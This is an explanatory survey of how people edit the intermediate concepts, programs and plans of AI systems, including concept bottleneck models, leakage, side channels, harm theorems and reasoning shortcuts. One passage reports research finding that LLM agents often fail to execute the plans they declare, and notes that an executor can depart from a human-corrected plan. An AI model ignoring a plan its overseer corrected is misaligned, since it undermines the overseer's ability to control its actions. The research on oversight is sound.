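# Human correction of intermediate concepts, programs and plans in AI systems

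## What it means to edit an intermediate state

Some AI systems work in stages and pass a readable result from one stage to the next. This intermediate state may be a list of properties detected in a photograph, a short program or a numbered plan. A person can edit it while the system is running, and the later stages then compute their output from the edited version. Researchers have studied this most closely in image classifiers.

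*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) describes a radiologist grading knee arthritis with a model that first estimates a few clinical findings from the X-ray and then derives a severity grade from them. For one patient, the model predicts a bone spur, but the radiologist sees that it is an image artefact. She sets the value for "bone spur present" to zero, and the model recomputes the grade. Her edit corrects one of the findings used to derive the grade without specifying the grade itself.

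### The encoder, the predictor and the edit

A concept is a human-named property, such as "bone spur present". The encoder, g, estimates the concepts from the raw input x, and the predictor, f, turns those estimates into an answer. The model's prediction is f(g(x)). In a concept bottleneck model, the predictor receives no information about the input except the concept values.

An edit replaces some of those values. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) write S for the set of concepts that a person changes. The edited list combines the person's values for the concepts in S with the encoder's estimates for the others, and applying f to this list gives the edited prediction. The encoder does not run again. The literature calls such an edit an "intervention", and it is a correction when the new value is the true one.

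A toy model with two concepts shows the arithmetic. Suppose the encoder outputs 0.9 for "bone spur" and 0.2 for "joint space narrowed", and the predictor computes a score (a logit) of

3 × spur + 2 × narrowing − 2.5.

The score is 2.7 + 0.4 − 2.5 = 0.6. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts it into a probability of about 0.65 that the arthritis is severe. When the radiologist sets the spur to 0, the score drops to −2.1 and the probability to about 0.11.

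The estimate for narrowing stays at 0.2, even if the two findings tend to occur together in real knees. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) attributes this to the standard design's assumption that concepts are independent given the image, which means that a corrected value gives no information about the other concepts. With bird photographs, for example, a person who corrects a bird's breast colour may have to correct the colour of its underparts separately, as Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*. Some newer designs learn how concepts vary together and adjust the related estimates automatically.

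Editing a concept changes only a number inside the model, so the concept need not cause the predicted outcome for a correction to help. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany a high arthritis grade without causing it. Replacing a wrong estimate of swelling with the true value can still improve the predicted grade, because swelling is evidence of the grade. If a what-if edit sets swelling to zero and the predicted grade falls, this shows how the predictor weighs swelling, but it gives no reason to think that a drug to reduce swelling would repair the joint.

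The slot labelled "bone spur" also has to track bone spurs. If the encoder estimates a concept badly, the values in that concept's slot may not mean what the label suggests, and Koh and colleagues would not expect edits to such a model to lead to meaningful results.

Koh and colleagues used two datasets that recur in this literature. The Osteoarthritis Initiative set (OAI) contains 36,369 knee X-ray observations from 4,172 patients. It includes an overall severity grade and radiologists' scores for findings such as bone spurs and joint narrowing, and Koh and colleagues kept ten of these findings. The Caltech-UCSD Birds set (CUB) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species and is usually used with 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour. Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same attribute values, chosen by majority vote.

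### Three ways to train the two parts

The formula f(g(x)) doesn't specify how to train f and g. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of doing so, using examples that each contain an image x, its true concept values c and the true answer y.

- Independent training fits the encoder to predict c from x, and separately fits the predictor to predict y from the true c. The two parts meet only when the system goes into use, and from then on the predictor receives estimates instead of the truth.
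- Sequential training fits the encoder first, in the same way, and then fits the predictor on the encoder's estimates.
- Joint training fits both at once. It minimises the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts, where λ is a number that the developer picks.

With λ close to zero, joint training produces an ordinary network that does not use the concepts, and as λ grows very large, it approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for the knees and λ = 0.01 for the birds. Before any edits, the choice of scheme made little difference on the knees. On the birds, the jointly trained network misidentified about 20% of the photographs and networks trained with the other two schemes about 24%, compared with 17.5% for a network with no concept training.

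Joint training does better there because it can adjust the concept values to suit the answer, but this increases the risk of leakage, where the values carry information beyond what their names cover. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes sequential training as a compromise in which the encoder learns without regard to the answer, which limits leakage, and the predictor trains on the same kind of noisy estimates it will receive in use. An independently trained predictor is trained only on true values, so it is at a disadvantage when it has to work from estimates.

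The position is reversed when a person makes corrections. A corrected value is the kind of input an independently trained predictor was trained on. It differs slightly from the inputs used to train a sequential or joint predictor, which were fractional values such as 0.7 and 0.9.

### Soft and hard values

The toy model passed soft values, 0.9 and 0.2, to its predictor. Hard values are estimates rounded to 0 or 1, so the predictor would instead receive "spur, no narrowing". Because the 0.2 for narrowing becomes 0, the probability of severe arthritis is then about 0.62 before the edit and 0.08 after it. Shin and colleagues explain that rounding prevents leakage but lowers accuracy. They also tested a compromise that treats the soft values as probabilities, draws several random lists of zeros and ones from them, and averages the resulting predictions.

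Editing is also more complicated when the predictor receives raw logits rather than probabilities, as it did in Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models. A probability of exactly 0 corresponds to a logit of minus infinity, so a person can't enter the true value directly. Koh and colleagues set the logit to the 5th percentile of that concept's logits over the training data for "absent" and to the 95th for "present", a choice they call ad hoc. When they connected the joint model's predictor to probabilities instead, edits worked better, but the error without edits rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. Marcou and colleagues still used the same two percentiles in 2026, but of the predicted probabilities.

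### Why some models do not respond to an edit

A model can predict a readable list of concepts without using them to produce its answer. Many networks have one branch from the image to the concepts and another from the image to the answer. Editing the concepts in such a multitask model doesn't change the answer, because no path leads from the concepts to the answer. The most accurate model that Koh and colleagues reported on the bird images, with an error of 16.2%, was a multitask model, so people could not correct its answers by editing its concepts.

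A probe is a small classifier that recovers concepts from the internal activity of an ordinary network that has already been trained. Koh and colleagues note that even when a probe recovers a concept well, it is unclear how to alter the network's activity so that only that concept changes.

A side channel lets information about the input reach the predictor without passing through the editable concepts. Developers add one because a list of named concepts rarely contains everything the task needs (a property called completeness). When Marcou and colleagues cut the bird concepts from 112 to 22, a bottleneck model with hard values identified 48% of the birds, while an unconstrained network identified 65%. A side channel can close that gap by giving the predictor extra, unnamed numbers.

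They can also carry the very thing that a person is trying to correct. Suppose the toy predictor had instead learned the score

1 × spur + 2 × narrowing + 2 × s − 2.5,

where s is an unnamed side-channel value that responds to the same bright patch on the X-ray and also stands at 0.9. The score before the edit is again 0.6, and the probability again 0.65. But when the radiologist sets the spur to 0, the probability falls only to 0.43, because s still registers the artefact. In most such designs nothing updates it. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) is explicit that in its own model the side-channel input stays fixed at its predicted value when someone edits a concept.

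How much a model relies on its side channel depends on how it is trained and on the channel's size. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, found that models trained only for accuracy relied on the side channel even when the concepts fully determined the answer, as in a task of adding two handwritten digits. Marcou and colleagues gave their bird model a side channel of either 20 or 500 values. With 20, correcting concepts still raised accuracy. With 500 and no special training, accuracy hardly changed however many concepts they corrected. Correction raised accuracy again when they added a training penalty for wrong answers given after correction, so editing can still work with a wide side channel.

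### Programs and plans

The definition of an edit also applies when the intermediate state is a program or a plan rather than a list of numbers. The executor, the component that carries out the program or plan, then takes the predictor's place.

In some systems the executor is an exact interpreter. In *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018) built a system that answers questions about computer-generated scenes of simple solids. One network turns the picture into a table that gives each object's shape, size, colour, material and position. Another turns the question into a program, which a set of fixed Python functions runs on the table. A person could correct either the table or the program. For example, if the question is what shape lies closest to the large cylinder, and the table lists that cylinder as small, changing one cell fixes the error, and the functions will then use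 the corrected value. The functions will run a bad edit just as exactly. If adjoining steps of a program do not fit together, the system picks an answer at random from those that the last step could have produced.

Other systems learn the executor from data. Yi and colleagues compared their system with an earlier model of this type and found that the earlier model tended to produce long, wrong programs and still arrive at the right answer. Its correct answers evidently did not depend on a correct program, so it is hard to say what repairing the program would have achieved. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (2019) falls between the two designs. Its program steps are fixed functions, but they operate on learned representations of the objects and pass along probabilities, such as a 0.8 chance that a given object belongs to the set of red things.

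Plans for language-model agents are mostly carried out by learned models. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested an arrangement with 248 people in which a language model drafts the steps of an everyday task such as booking a flight, the user may revise them, and a language model then converts each step into actions with software tools. That last conversion is a prediction. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) gave agents' own plans to a generic executor, which chose one action at a time in response to what had just happened. The executor received the plan as part of its input text, but nothing forced it to follow the plan. Depending on the model and the benchmark, between 12% and 68% of runs carried out the declared steps in order, even though the check allowed extra actions between steps. No person had edited these plans,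 but an executor can depart from a corrected plan in the same way.

### How editing differs from other oversight

A radiologist who disagrees with the model has other options. She can override the output by crossing out "severe" and writing "mild". If the system takes actions, she can refuse to approve one. She can also stop the system or ask its developers to retrain it. EU law requires some of these powers for high-risk systems. *Article 14*, the European Commission's published text of the AI Act's rules on human oversight, lists the ability to disregard, override or reverse an output, to intervene in the system's operation, and to halt it with a stop button or something similar. It does not mention intermediate states, though "intervene in the operation" is broad enough to cover editing one.

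A person asked to approve an agent's action can only allow or block it, and adds no information of her own. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends such a confirmation step before an agent does something irreversible, and treats pausing the agent or taking over from it as a separate mechanism. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) warns that an approval step provides no oversight when people approve as a matter of routine. An edit at least requires someone to enter a value, although a busy reader can accept a list of concepts without checking it as easily as she can a proposed action.

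Stopping and retraining differ from editing mainly in how long their effect lasts. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of an office coffee machine. Turning the knob for a stronger cup affects only that cup, whereas changing the default affects everyone. Editing a concept is like turning the knob. The system continues with the current case using the correction, but it will detect the same false spur in tomorrow's X-ray if the same artefact appears, unless somebody retrains the encoder. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, assign correction and retraining to different people. A radiologist corrects one patient's report as it appears, while a system designer watches for a decline over many cases and eventually retrains the system.

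Overriding the output is the closest rival, since it too concerns a single case, and it is less work. In Herrmann's ranking of interventions by mental effort, changing a decision comes below changing the data or rules behind it, because the person who changes the data has to anticipate what will follow. (The ranking rests on a psychological theory of how people plan actions, and Herrmann did not test it on users.)

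The extra effort can be worthwhile when a person knows only part of the answer. Many people who can't pick out a bird's species from 200 can still see that its wing is black. They can't supply the right species when the model gets it wrong, but they can correct the wing color and let the predictor combine it with the rest of the intermediate state. Edits also let an overseer explore alternatives. Herrmann imagines a plant operator who doubts a warning that a pump is about to fail, raises the alarm threshold, and checks whether the system would still have caught the real failures in its records.

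One clear advantage of an override is that it always takes effect. If the radiologist writes "mild", the final grade is "mild". If she edits the spur instead, and her model has the side channel described above, the model outputs a 43% probability of severe arthritis, and the screen may not show her that the artefact still affects the prediction.

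## Proofs and counterexamples on when a correct edit helps

On average, an ideal forecaster does no worse after learning another true fact. In information theory, this is the inequality H(Y | A, B) ≤ H(Y | A), where H(Y | A) is the average uncertainty about Y, in bits, that remains after learning A. This seems to imply that correcting a concept should help, or at least do no harm.

An edit departs from this ideal in two ways. First, the person's value replaces the encoder's estimate instead of being combined with it, so any other information in the estimate is lost. Second, the predictor is a fixed function, and nothing in its input indicates that one of the values now comes from a person. Small constructed examples prove that either departure can make a correct edit produce a wrong answer.

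### Completeness and leakage

A list of concepts C is complete for an answer Y if the true concept values determine the answer, that is, if H(Y | C) = 0. Espinosa Zarlenga notes in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that Koh and colleagues' version of the bird dataset is complete because each species has its own attribute profile. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* gives an example of an incomplete list, from clothing. The concept "tops" covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, so knowing that a garment is a top leaves three candidates. If the three are equally common, H(Y | C) is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and a predictor that sees only this concept can't be right more than a third of the time.

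Espinosa Zarlenga uses a slightly different test, I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0. Mutual information, I, is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, so the test is met when the image X reveals almost nothing about the answer Y that the concepts C do not. The two tests differ when labels are noisy. If radiologists grade identical X-rays differently, H(Y | C) stays above zero even when the concepts capture everything visible and I(Y; X | C) is zero.

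Leakage has two formal definitions, both comparing the encoder's value for concept i, written Ĉᵢ, with the true value Cᵢ. Inter-concept leakage occurs when Ĉᵢ carries more information about another concept Cⱼ than Cᵢ does (I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)). Task leakage occurs when Ĉᵢ carries more information about the answer Y than Cᵢ does (I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)).

Suppose two bird species both have black wings, and the encoder outputs 0.95 for "black wing" on one species and 0.75 on the other. The true value is 1 for both, so the concept can't separate them, but a predictor can learn to separate them from the difference in the encoder's outputs. A person who confirms the black wing by entering 1 removes that difference. The prediction may then get worse, even though her value is correct and the encoder's estimate was already on the right side of one half.

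Researchers can only estimate these information quantities in real models. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* therefore uses a simpler measure, which is how far a model's accuracy exceeds a ceiling set by the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. A model that has only the concept "tops" but names 80% of the garments correctly exceeds the ceiling by about 47 percentage points. The measure misses leakage in a model that stays below the ceiling. Models with a side channel are exempt because they can exceed the ceiling legitimately.

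### Harm, partial harm and monotonicity

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, define the harm of a correction as a difference between two averages. Let R(S) be the model's expected loss when a person sets every concept in the set S to its true value, while the other estimates and the side channel stay as they were. With no corrections the loss is R(∅), and the intervention harm is

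η(S) = R(S) − R(∅).

Correcting a set of concepts S counts as harmful if η(S) is above zero and as safe otherwise. The harm is called full, or "endpoint", harm if S contains every named concept, and partial harm if S leaves some out. Partial harm matters more in practice, because a model may have hundreds of concepts and a person will check only a few. Since η is an average, a correction that counts as safe can still make the result worse in individual cases.

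Verghese and colleagues argue for a stricter requirement, monotonicity: for every set S and every concept i outside it,

R(S ∪ {i}) ≤ R(S).

If no single further correction ever raises the loss, a property called monotonicity, then no set of corrections can leave the loss above its starting value, so no set is harmful. The converse is false, because a model's loss can fall from 0.30 to 0.10 after one correction and then rise to 0.20 after a second. The model is never worse than at the start, but the second correction still raised the loss. Verifying monotonicity also takes many checks, since a model with k concepts has k × 2^(k−1) possible single-correction steps, which is 80 for five concepts and 5,120 for ten.

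Corrections can be harmless without being useful. In a multitask network, no path leads from the concepts to the answer, so η(S) = 0 for every S and the network satisfies monotonicity. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026) warns that a training objective that minimises the harm of corrections can also remove their benefit. A useful model needs R(S) to fall, at least for the sets that people are likely to correct.

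Correcting all the concepts can't do harm if the concept list is complete, the model has no side channel, and the predictor gives the right answer for every true list of concepts. It follows from the definitions that full correction then brings the loss to zero. This guarantee doesn't cover partial correction, and it doesn't hold if the model has a side channel.

### A side channel that records the encoder's mistakes

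In one toy model, the only concept, c, is 0 or 1 equally often, and the true answer is c. The encoder's estimate, ĉ, is wrong in 10% of cases. A side channel, z, is 1 when ĉ is wrong and 0 otherwise. The predictor outputs ĉ XOR z ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if ĉ and z differ and 0 if they match.

| Share of cases | True c | Estimate ĉ | Side channel z | Answer before the edit | Answer after correcting c |
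|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (right) | 0 (right) |
| 45% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (right) | 1 (right) |
| 5% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 (right) | 1 (wrong) |
| 5% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (right) | 0 (wrong) |

Before any edit, the model is always right because the side channel z cancels each of the encoder's mistakes. When a person corrects ĉ, z stays fixed, so the predictor still compensates for a mistake that is no longer there. Every correction that changes ĉ therefore produces a wrong answer. Accuracy falls from 100% to 90%, so the harm is 0.1 if the loss is the fraction of wrong answers.

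The concept list is complete because c is the answer. A predictor that ignored z and copied ĉ would score 90% before editing and 100% after. Training that rewards only unedited accuracy would favor the XOR version.

### Whether the bottleneck was ever there

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that leaving out the side channel does not solve the problem. The usual training objective rewards the encoder for making each concept recoverable from its slot, the number or numbers that the model sets aside for that concept, but does not penalise the slot for holding other information. In the worst case, one slot could encode the entire image and still meet the objective. When the concept list is incomplete, the extra information also makes the answers more accurate, so training favours including it.

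If many slot values mean "present" but differ in what else they encode, a person who knows the concept is present still doesn't know which number to enter. The common procedure chooses the number using the inverse of the logistic function, or falls back on percentiles, as Koh and colleagues did. Almudévar and colleagues point out that this inversion violates Bayes' rule, because the likely slot values for a present concept depend on how common each value is overall, which the inversion ignores. When the values fall into two clusters, the inverse can poorly match the values that "present" cases actually have.

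They also found that these models can assign near-certain probability to two colours at once, because developers usually split a concept with several options, such as colour, into separate yes-or-no concepts. Correcting "black" alone would then leave a mistaken "brown" in place. In experiments on the bird images, Espinosa Zarlenga avoids this by correcting all the options in a group together.

Almudévar and colleagues' remedy is to penalize, during training, any information a slot carries about the image beyond its own concept. This can greatly reduce accuracy. In one test, the task was to name an object's shape, but the concepts contained little information about shape. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 99.9%, while the model with the strongest penalty scored 24.9%. If the true concepts allow a maximum accuracy of about 25%, then about 75 points of the ordinary model's accuracy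 came from leakage. On bird images with twelve of 27 attribute groups as concepts, the drop was smaller, from 77.6% to 73.5%. Almudévar and colleagues say that the lower accuracy should not count against their model, since it shows that predictions rely less on information outside the concepts.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga draws the opposite conclusion from the same trade-off, starting from the claim that real concept lists are normally incomplete. Annotation is expensive, and developers can't foresee every concept a task will need. Concept-based models that use lists generated by foundation models are still less accurate than opaque networks. This last evidence is indirect, since a model can be less accurate for other reasons, but Almudévar and colleagues also consider complete lists unrealistic.

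An incomplete set of concepts necessarily limits the accuracy of any predictor that uses only their true values, as the clothing example showed. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of a classifier that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales.

The next step is a value judgement that people will not give up much accuracy for a more readable model, for which Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies. The two sides disagree mainly on this point, because Almudévar and colleagues accept lower accuracy in exchange for edits that change only what they are supposed to change. Anyone who rejects that trade-off has to let the predictor receive information that the concepts lack, through leakage or a side channel (which Espinosa Zarlenga treats as a form of leakage).

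It remains to show that the extra information need not spoil corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga divides each concept's slot into a part that an edit overwrites, C̄ᵢ, and a residual, Rᵢ, that the edit leaves alone. Leakage is "benign" if two conditions hold, where R stands for all the residuals together and the subscript −i means "all except i":

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residual contains everything that the image reveals about the answer beyond the concepts.
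- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). The part that an edit overwrites adds as much about the answer, given the rest of the intermediate state, as the true concept adds given the other true concepts.

In the clothing example, sufficiency requires the residual to distinguish a T-shirt from a pullover. Localisation fails if the residual also records whether the garment is a top, because the predictor can then work without the "tops" slot.

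Espinosa Zarlenga proves that training to minimise the loss on the answer after correcting all the concepts achieves sufficiency. After a full correction, the predictor takes C and R as input. If it is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, its lowest possible cross-entropy loss is H(Y | C, R), which equals H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C). The first term is a property of the data, so this minimum can be lowered only by raising the second term, the information about Y that the residual adds to the concepts.

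The proof assumes that edits change only the concept part of the state. Espinosa Zarlenga has only a hypothesis for localisation, which is that networks tend to learn simple solutions and that reading a concept from where edits write it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

Espinosa Zarlenga also concedes that the two conditions can't guarantee useful corrections, since these depend on the predictor as well. The XOR model is an example, because it meets both conditions exactly and corrections still do harm. Sufficiency holds because the concept already determines the answer, so z adds no information. Localisation holds because the true c carries one bit about the answer, and so does ĉ once z is known.

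### Theorem 1: near-perfect conditions and unlimited harm

Verghese and colleagues, whose co-authors include Espinosa Zarlenga, turned this concession into a theorem about incomplete concepts, the situation in which the defence of leakage matters. Take any error rate p between 0 and ½ and any positive number n. Their Theorem 1 states that there is a model with these properties:

- The encoder gets the concept wrong with probability p.
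- Localisation holds exactly.
- Sufficiency falls short by only h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).
- Correcting the concept raises the expected squared error by at least np.

Because h(p) approaches zero as p does, and n can be arbitrarily large, the two conditions can hold almost exactly while the harm grows without bound.

The proof constructs such a model. The named concept C and an unnamed factor U are independent coin flips, and the true answer is Y = C + bU, with b = √(n + 1). The side channel holds Z = Ĉ XOR U, where Ĉ is the encoder's estimate of C, so U can be recovered only by combining Z with Ĉ. The predictor recovers U this way and outputs ĉ + b × (ĉ XOR z).

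In an example with b = 10 and p = 0.1, suppose C is 1 and U is 0, so the true answer is 1. The encoder mistakenly outputs 0, which makes Z equal to 0. The model then outputs 0, which is off by 1. When a person corrects the concept to 1, the predictor computes 1 XOR 0 = 1, which wrongly indicates that the unnamed factor is present, and outputs 11, which is off by 10. Over all cases, the mean squared error rises from 0.1 to 10.

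The predictor in this example is the best possible one for unedited inputs, with its output rounded to the nearest possible answer. Without the rounding, the correction does slightly more harm. No predictor that sees only the corrected state can get the mean squared error below 9, because the true C and Z together reveal U only 90% of the time. The correction replaces the encoder's original estimate, which is needed to decode Z. A model that kept the old estimate alongside the correction could compute the answer exactly.

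The correction in this construction moves the error from a small term to a large one, and the harm can grow without limit because b can. The share of wrong answers stays at 10%, so a loss that only counted right and wrong answers would show no harm in this model, although it would in the XOR model. The conditions are also not close to perfect at p = 0.1, where sufficiency falls short by 0.47 of one bit. Reducing the shortfall to about 0.01 bits requires an error rate near 0.001, and b must then be above 31 for the harm to exceed 1.

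Theorem 1 shows that sufficiency and localisation do not guarantee that corrections are safe. It is not an argument against training on fully corrected inputs. If a side channel held U directly, sufficiency would hold exactly and correcting C would remove all the error. Espinosa Zarlenga's objective favours that arrangement, but it does not constrain partly corrected states.

Verghese and colleagues suggest that partial corrections often go wrong because they create combinations that were absent from the predictor's training data, such as one corrected concept among related concepts that are still wrong. This can happen even when the list of concepts is complete. But it is not the only cause. In the model from their proof, each pair of values is exactly as common after correction as before, so a check for unusual inputs would find nothing.

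The theorem is also an existence proof, so it doesn't establish how often training produces such a model. Verghese and colleagues studied that separately and found that partial harm was common in trained bird classifiers.

### Right answers from wrongly grounded concepts

A slot can also hold the wrong concept altogether while the system still gives right answers. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews this failure, known as a reasoning shortcut. It affects systems that use an encoder to detect concepts and logical rules to derive the answer from them, when developers train the encoder only on final answers.

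Their main example is a car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. The rule treats the two alike, so an encoder that confuses them still gets every decision right. Suppose a pedestrian is crossing, there is no red light, and the encoder has the two concepts the wrong way round:

| State | Pedestrian | Red light | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| True situation | yes | no | stop |
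| Encoder's output | no | yes | stop |
| After correcting only the red light | no | no | go |
| After correcting both | yes | no | stop |

The car drives at the pedestrian if a person correctly deletes the nonexistent red light but has not yet added the pedestrian. Making both corrections is safe, by the earlier argument, because there is no side channel, the concepts are complete and the rule is exact. Adding the pedestrian first also keeps the output at "stop" throughout. But a person may well delete the red light first, because it is the system's stated reason for stopping.

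Marconato and colleagues prove that more training data can't rule out such shortcuts. If a rule gives the same answer for two different concept lists, one can modify an encoder that is always right to output one list when the other is correct. The original and modified encoders fit any number of stop-or-go examples equally well. The proof assumes that the encoder is flexible enough to represent either solution and that the true concepts determine the answer.

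The proof shows only that a wrong solution exists; training may still find the right one. Marconato and colleagues list many benchmark tasks on which systems learned shortcuts, but they say it is hard to estimate how often this happens in real applications. Accuracy figures don't help, because a system that learned a shortcut can be as accurate as one that didn't.

One can at least ask whether an explicit set of rules permits a shortcut. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) describes a system that must assign the digits 0 to 3 to four kinds of image, knowing only that the first and last digits add up to 3, as do the middle two. Eight one-to-one assignments satisfy both rules, but only one is intended. Telling the system which image shows a 1 also settles the 2, but 0 and 3 remain interchangeable.

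Takemura and colleagues prove that a set of rules has a shortcut if it allows any two concepts to be swapped, as the traffic rule does. Rules that allow no swaps can still have shortcuts, because concepts can also rotate. For example, if the rules say only that each of three digits follows the one before it, counting 0, 1, 2 and then 0 again, then 0-1-2, 1-2-0 and 2-0-1 all fit, but swapping any two digits breaks the rules. Takemura and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds every shortcut in a given set of rules, and prove that deciding whether a set is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large sets.

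Concept bottleneck models normally train the encoder on concept labels, which removes much of the ambiguity about what each slot means. But the predictor can still learn the wrong rule, even from accurate concepts. Marconato and colleagues describe a task of deciding whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs are even-even, odd-odd or odd-even, but never even-odd. If odd is coded as 1 and even as 0, a predictor that subtracts the second value from the first gets all the training pairs right. If the encoder then misreads an even-odd pair as odd-odd, correcting the first digit produces the one combination missing from training, and the predictor outputs −1 instead of 1.

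## Simulated corrections with perfect labels

Constructed examples show that a correct edit can do harm, but not how often edits help in models that people actually train. Most of the evidence on this comes from experiments in which a program makes the edits instead of a person. The program copies true concept values from the dataset's labels into the intermediate state to simulate an expert who is never wrong.

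### The standard experiment

A typical experiment goes like this:

1. Train the encoder and the predictor, and set aside some labelled test images.
2. Run the model on a test image and record its concept estimates and its answer.
3. Pick a concept, at random or by some rule, and overwrite its estimate with the label.
4. Run the predictor again on the edited list.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every concept, or a fixed number of them, has its true value.
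6. Average the error over all the test images and plot it against the number of concepts corrected.

The program overwrites an estimate whether or not it was wrong, so many of the "corrections" in these plots only turn a 0.9 into a 1.

Koh and colleagues ran this experiment on knee X-rays in 2020. They ranked the ten findings once, using validation data, and then corrected them in that order for every patient. Correcting two findings cut the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity grade from 0 to 3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained model, whose predictor had learned from true values, did best.

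For the bird photographs, they corrected related attributes as a group, because a person looking at a wing can report its colour without answering a separate question about every possible colour. Accuracy rose substantially there too, but only after they had corrected several groups. The program chose groups at random, so many of its corrections probably did little to help identify the bird.

A model's accuracy before correction was a poor guide to how much corrections would improve it. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer predictor in the knee model with a single linear layer, accuracy without corrections was similar but corrections helped less, and they could not explain why. Researchers therefore have to test each design with corrections, and give every design the same help for a fair comparison. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which proposes synthetic benchmarks for these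 models, fixes both the rule for picking concepts and the maximum number of corrections per image, so the designs differ only in how a corrected value reaches the answer.

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) made paired comparisons of this kind in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*. They retrained several families of concept model with a penalty on how much information the concepts carry about the image, and report that leakage fell and corrections became more effective. Accuracy without edits also often rose, for example from 75.9% to 77.8% for one bird classifier. A related penalty from Almudévar and colleagues had lowered accuracy on birds, but their model had fewer than half of the attribute groups, which may have made it rely more on leaked information.

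### Letting one correction update other concepts

Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) report in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a baseline bottleneck model needed an average of 13 corrections per bird photograph to raise its accuracy from about 68% to 90%. They attribute much of this number to the standard design, which doesn't update related concepts when one is corrected.

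Their remedy is a small extra network, the realignment module, which takes the concept list after each correction and re-estimates the concepts that nobody has corrected. Singhi and colleagues train it by simulating sequences of corrections on labelled images and penalising the errors that remain in the concept list after each correction. The module never changes a value that a person has entered, and developers can add it to a finished model without retraining the rest. It also affects which concept the system asks about next. For example, if confirming a white wing makes the belly colour nearly certain, the system can ask about something else. In some tests, realignment cut the number of corrections needed to reach a given accuracy by more than 70%.

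Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) use an explicit probability model instead. In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, the encoder outputs an average logit for each concept and a covariance matrix, which records how far the logits tend to rise and fall together. The model treats the logits as a multivariate normal distribution, for which there is a standard formula for updating some values after learning others. When a person corrects one concept i, every other concept j changes as follows:

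new logit of j = old logit of j + (covariance of i and j ÷ variance of i) × (change in the logit of i).

Suppose the encoder gives a bird a probability of 0.3 for "mainly yellow" and 0.4 for "yellow crown", which correspond to logits of −0.85 and −0.41. A person confirms that the bird is mainly yellow, and the system raises that logit by 3. If the covariance divided by the variance is 0.8, the logit for the crown rises by 2.4, to 1.99, and its probability rises from 0.4 to 0.88. With several corrected concepts S and remaining concepts R, matrices replace the ratio:

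new μ_R = μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (η′_S − μ_S),

where μ is the list of average logits, Σ the covariance matrix and η′ the logits that stand in for the person's entries.

The size of the change matters more here than in an ordinary model, because it also moves the other concepts. Koh and colleagues entered "present" as the 95th percentile of a concept's logits. Suppose that percentile is 3 but the encoder's estimate for this bird is already 4. A person who agreed with the model and entered "present" would then lower the logit by 1, and the formula would make a yellow crown less likely. Vandenhirtz and colleagues avoid this by requiring the logit to move in the direction of the person's entry, and they limit how far it moves to what the model's uncertainty makes plausible.

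*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* points out that a full covariance matrix scales poorly, because the number of values grows with the square of the number of concepts. For the 112 bird attributes, the matrix has more than 6,000 distinct numbers per image. Vandenhirtz and colleagues also offer a version with one matrix for the whole dataset, which is simpler but assumes that concepts are related in the same way in every image. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds the covariance to an existing model, which avoids retraining it from scratch.

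The latent-class design replaces the matrix with a hidden category for each image. If one category consists of birds that are yellow all over, confirming a yellow breast makes that category more probable, which makes a yellow crown more probable too. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports more effective corrections than the competing methods on all four datasets tested.

All these methods rely on which concepts typically occur together. If birds with a yellow breast rarely have a black crown, then for a bird that has both, correctly entering the breast color can worsen an estimate of the crown color that was already correct.

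### Editing vectors instead of numbers

In a concept embedding model, a vector takes the place of the single number for each concept. The encoder computes two vectors from the image, one for the concept being present and one for its being absent, and mixes them according to the estimated probability p:

embedding = p × (present vector) + (1 − p) × (absent vector).

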